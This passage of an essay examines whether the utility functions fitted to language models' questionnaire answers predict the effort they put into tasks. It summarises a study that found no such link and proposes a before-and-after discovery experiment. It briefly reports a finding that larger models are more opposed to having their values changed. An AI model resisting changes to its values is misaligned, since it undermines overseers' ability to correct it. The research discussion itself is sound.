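A utility function that fits a model's answers might still have little to do with what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the standard measurement on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

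The better prize made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations.

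A model's ranking of outcomes in a questionnaire seems to be a poor guide to what it will put effort into, at least in writing tasks like these. It seems less likely that the models simply didn't believe in the sponsor. A maximizer that thought the promise was empty would ignore it, but the models wrote worse when the prize was something harmful than when there was no prize, so they weren't ignoring the promises altogether. This gap between rankings and effort is a bigger problem for the coherence argument than a few cycles, since the argument is supposed to predict what a system will do.

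### A before-and-after test

None of these studies ranks a set of options, introduces something new, and then ranks the old options again to see whether their order has changed. Mazeika and colleagues came close by adding outcomes in which the model's preference between two old outcomes had flipped in the future, then recomputing all the utilities. They used the results to show that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but they didn't report whether the ranking of the old outcomes had changed. Ajayi and colleagues added new versions of old statements but didn't measure the original ranking again.

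Adding items to a questionnaire wouldn't be enough in any case. A language model has read about most things already, and if every question starts a new conversation, it can't have discovered anything since the last one. A proper test has to produce a real discovery, and it might go like this:

1. Invent a setting, such as a planet with made-up species and tools, so that the model can't have read about it. Collect the model's choices among the options there, including some gambles, and fit a utility function.
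2. In the same conversation, let some copies of the model discover a new option, a finer distinction within an old outcome, or an unexpected side effect. Give other copies an equally long text that has nothing to do with the choices.
3. Ask every copy to make the old choices again, both with and without any new option on offer.
4. Tell a separate group of copies everything from the beginning, and ask them to make the same choices.

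Suppose the original utilities predict 94% of choices at first, 93% after the irrelevant text and 80% after the discovery. The discovery then accounts for about 13 points of the 14-point drop. The irrelevant text should have little effect, because Mazeika and colleagues found that long software logs barely changed the utilities of the two models they checked. Reliably detecting a smaller drop, from 94% to 90%, would take roughly 700 independent choices in each group.

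A drop wouldn't prove that the model was incoherent, because a side effect can be a good reason to rank the old options differently. The test therefore needs the fully informed group for comparison. If the copies that made the discovery end up with the same preferences as those that knew all along, one utility function and one prior may fit the model throughout. If they don't, the model's preferences depend on the order in which it learned things, and an observer would need to know that order to predict its choices.

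The gambles would show whether the model's attitude to old risks had changed even where its ranking hadn't. The choices made when the new option is available would show whether an option the model rejects can still reverse its choice between two others, as the email about Bob reversed his manager's choice. The experimenter could also offer swaps before and after the discovery and count only the losses the model could have avoided by following a plan it could describe at the start.
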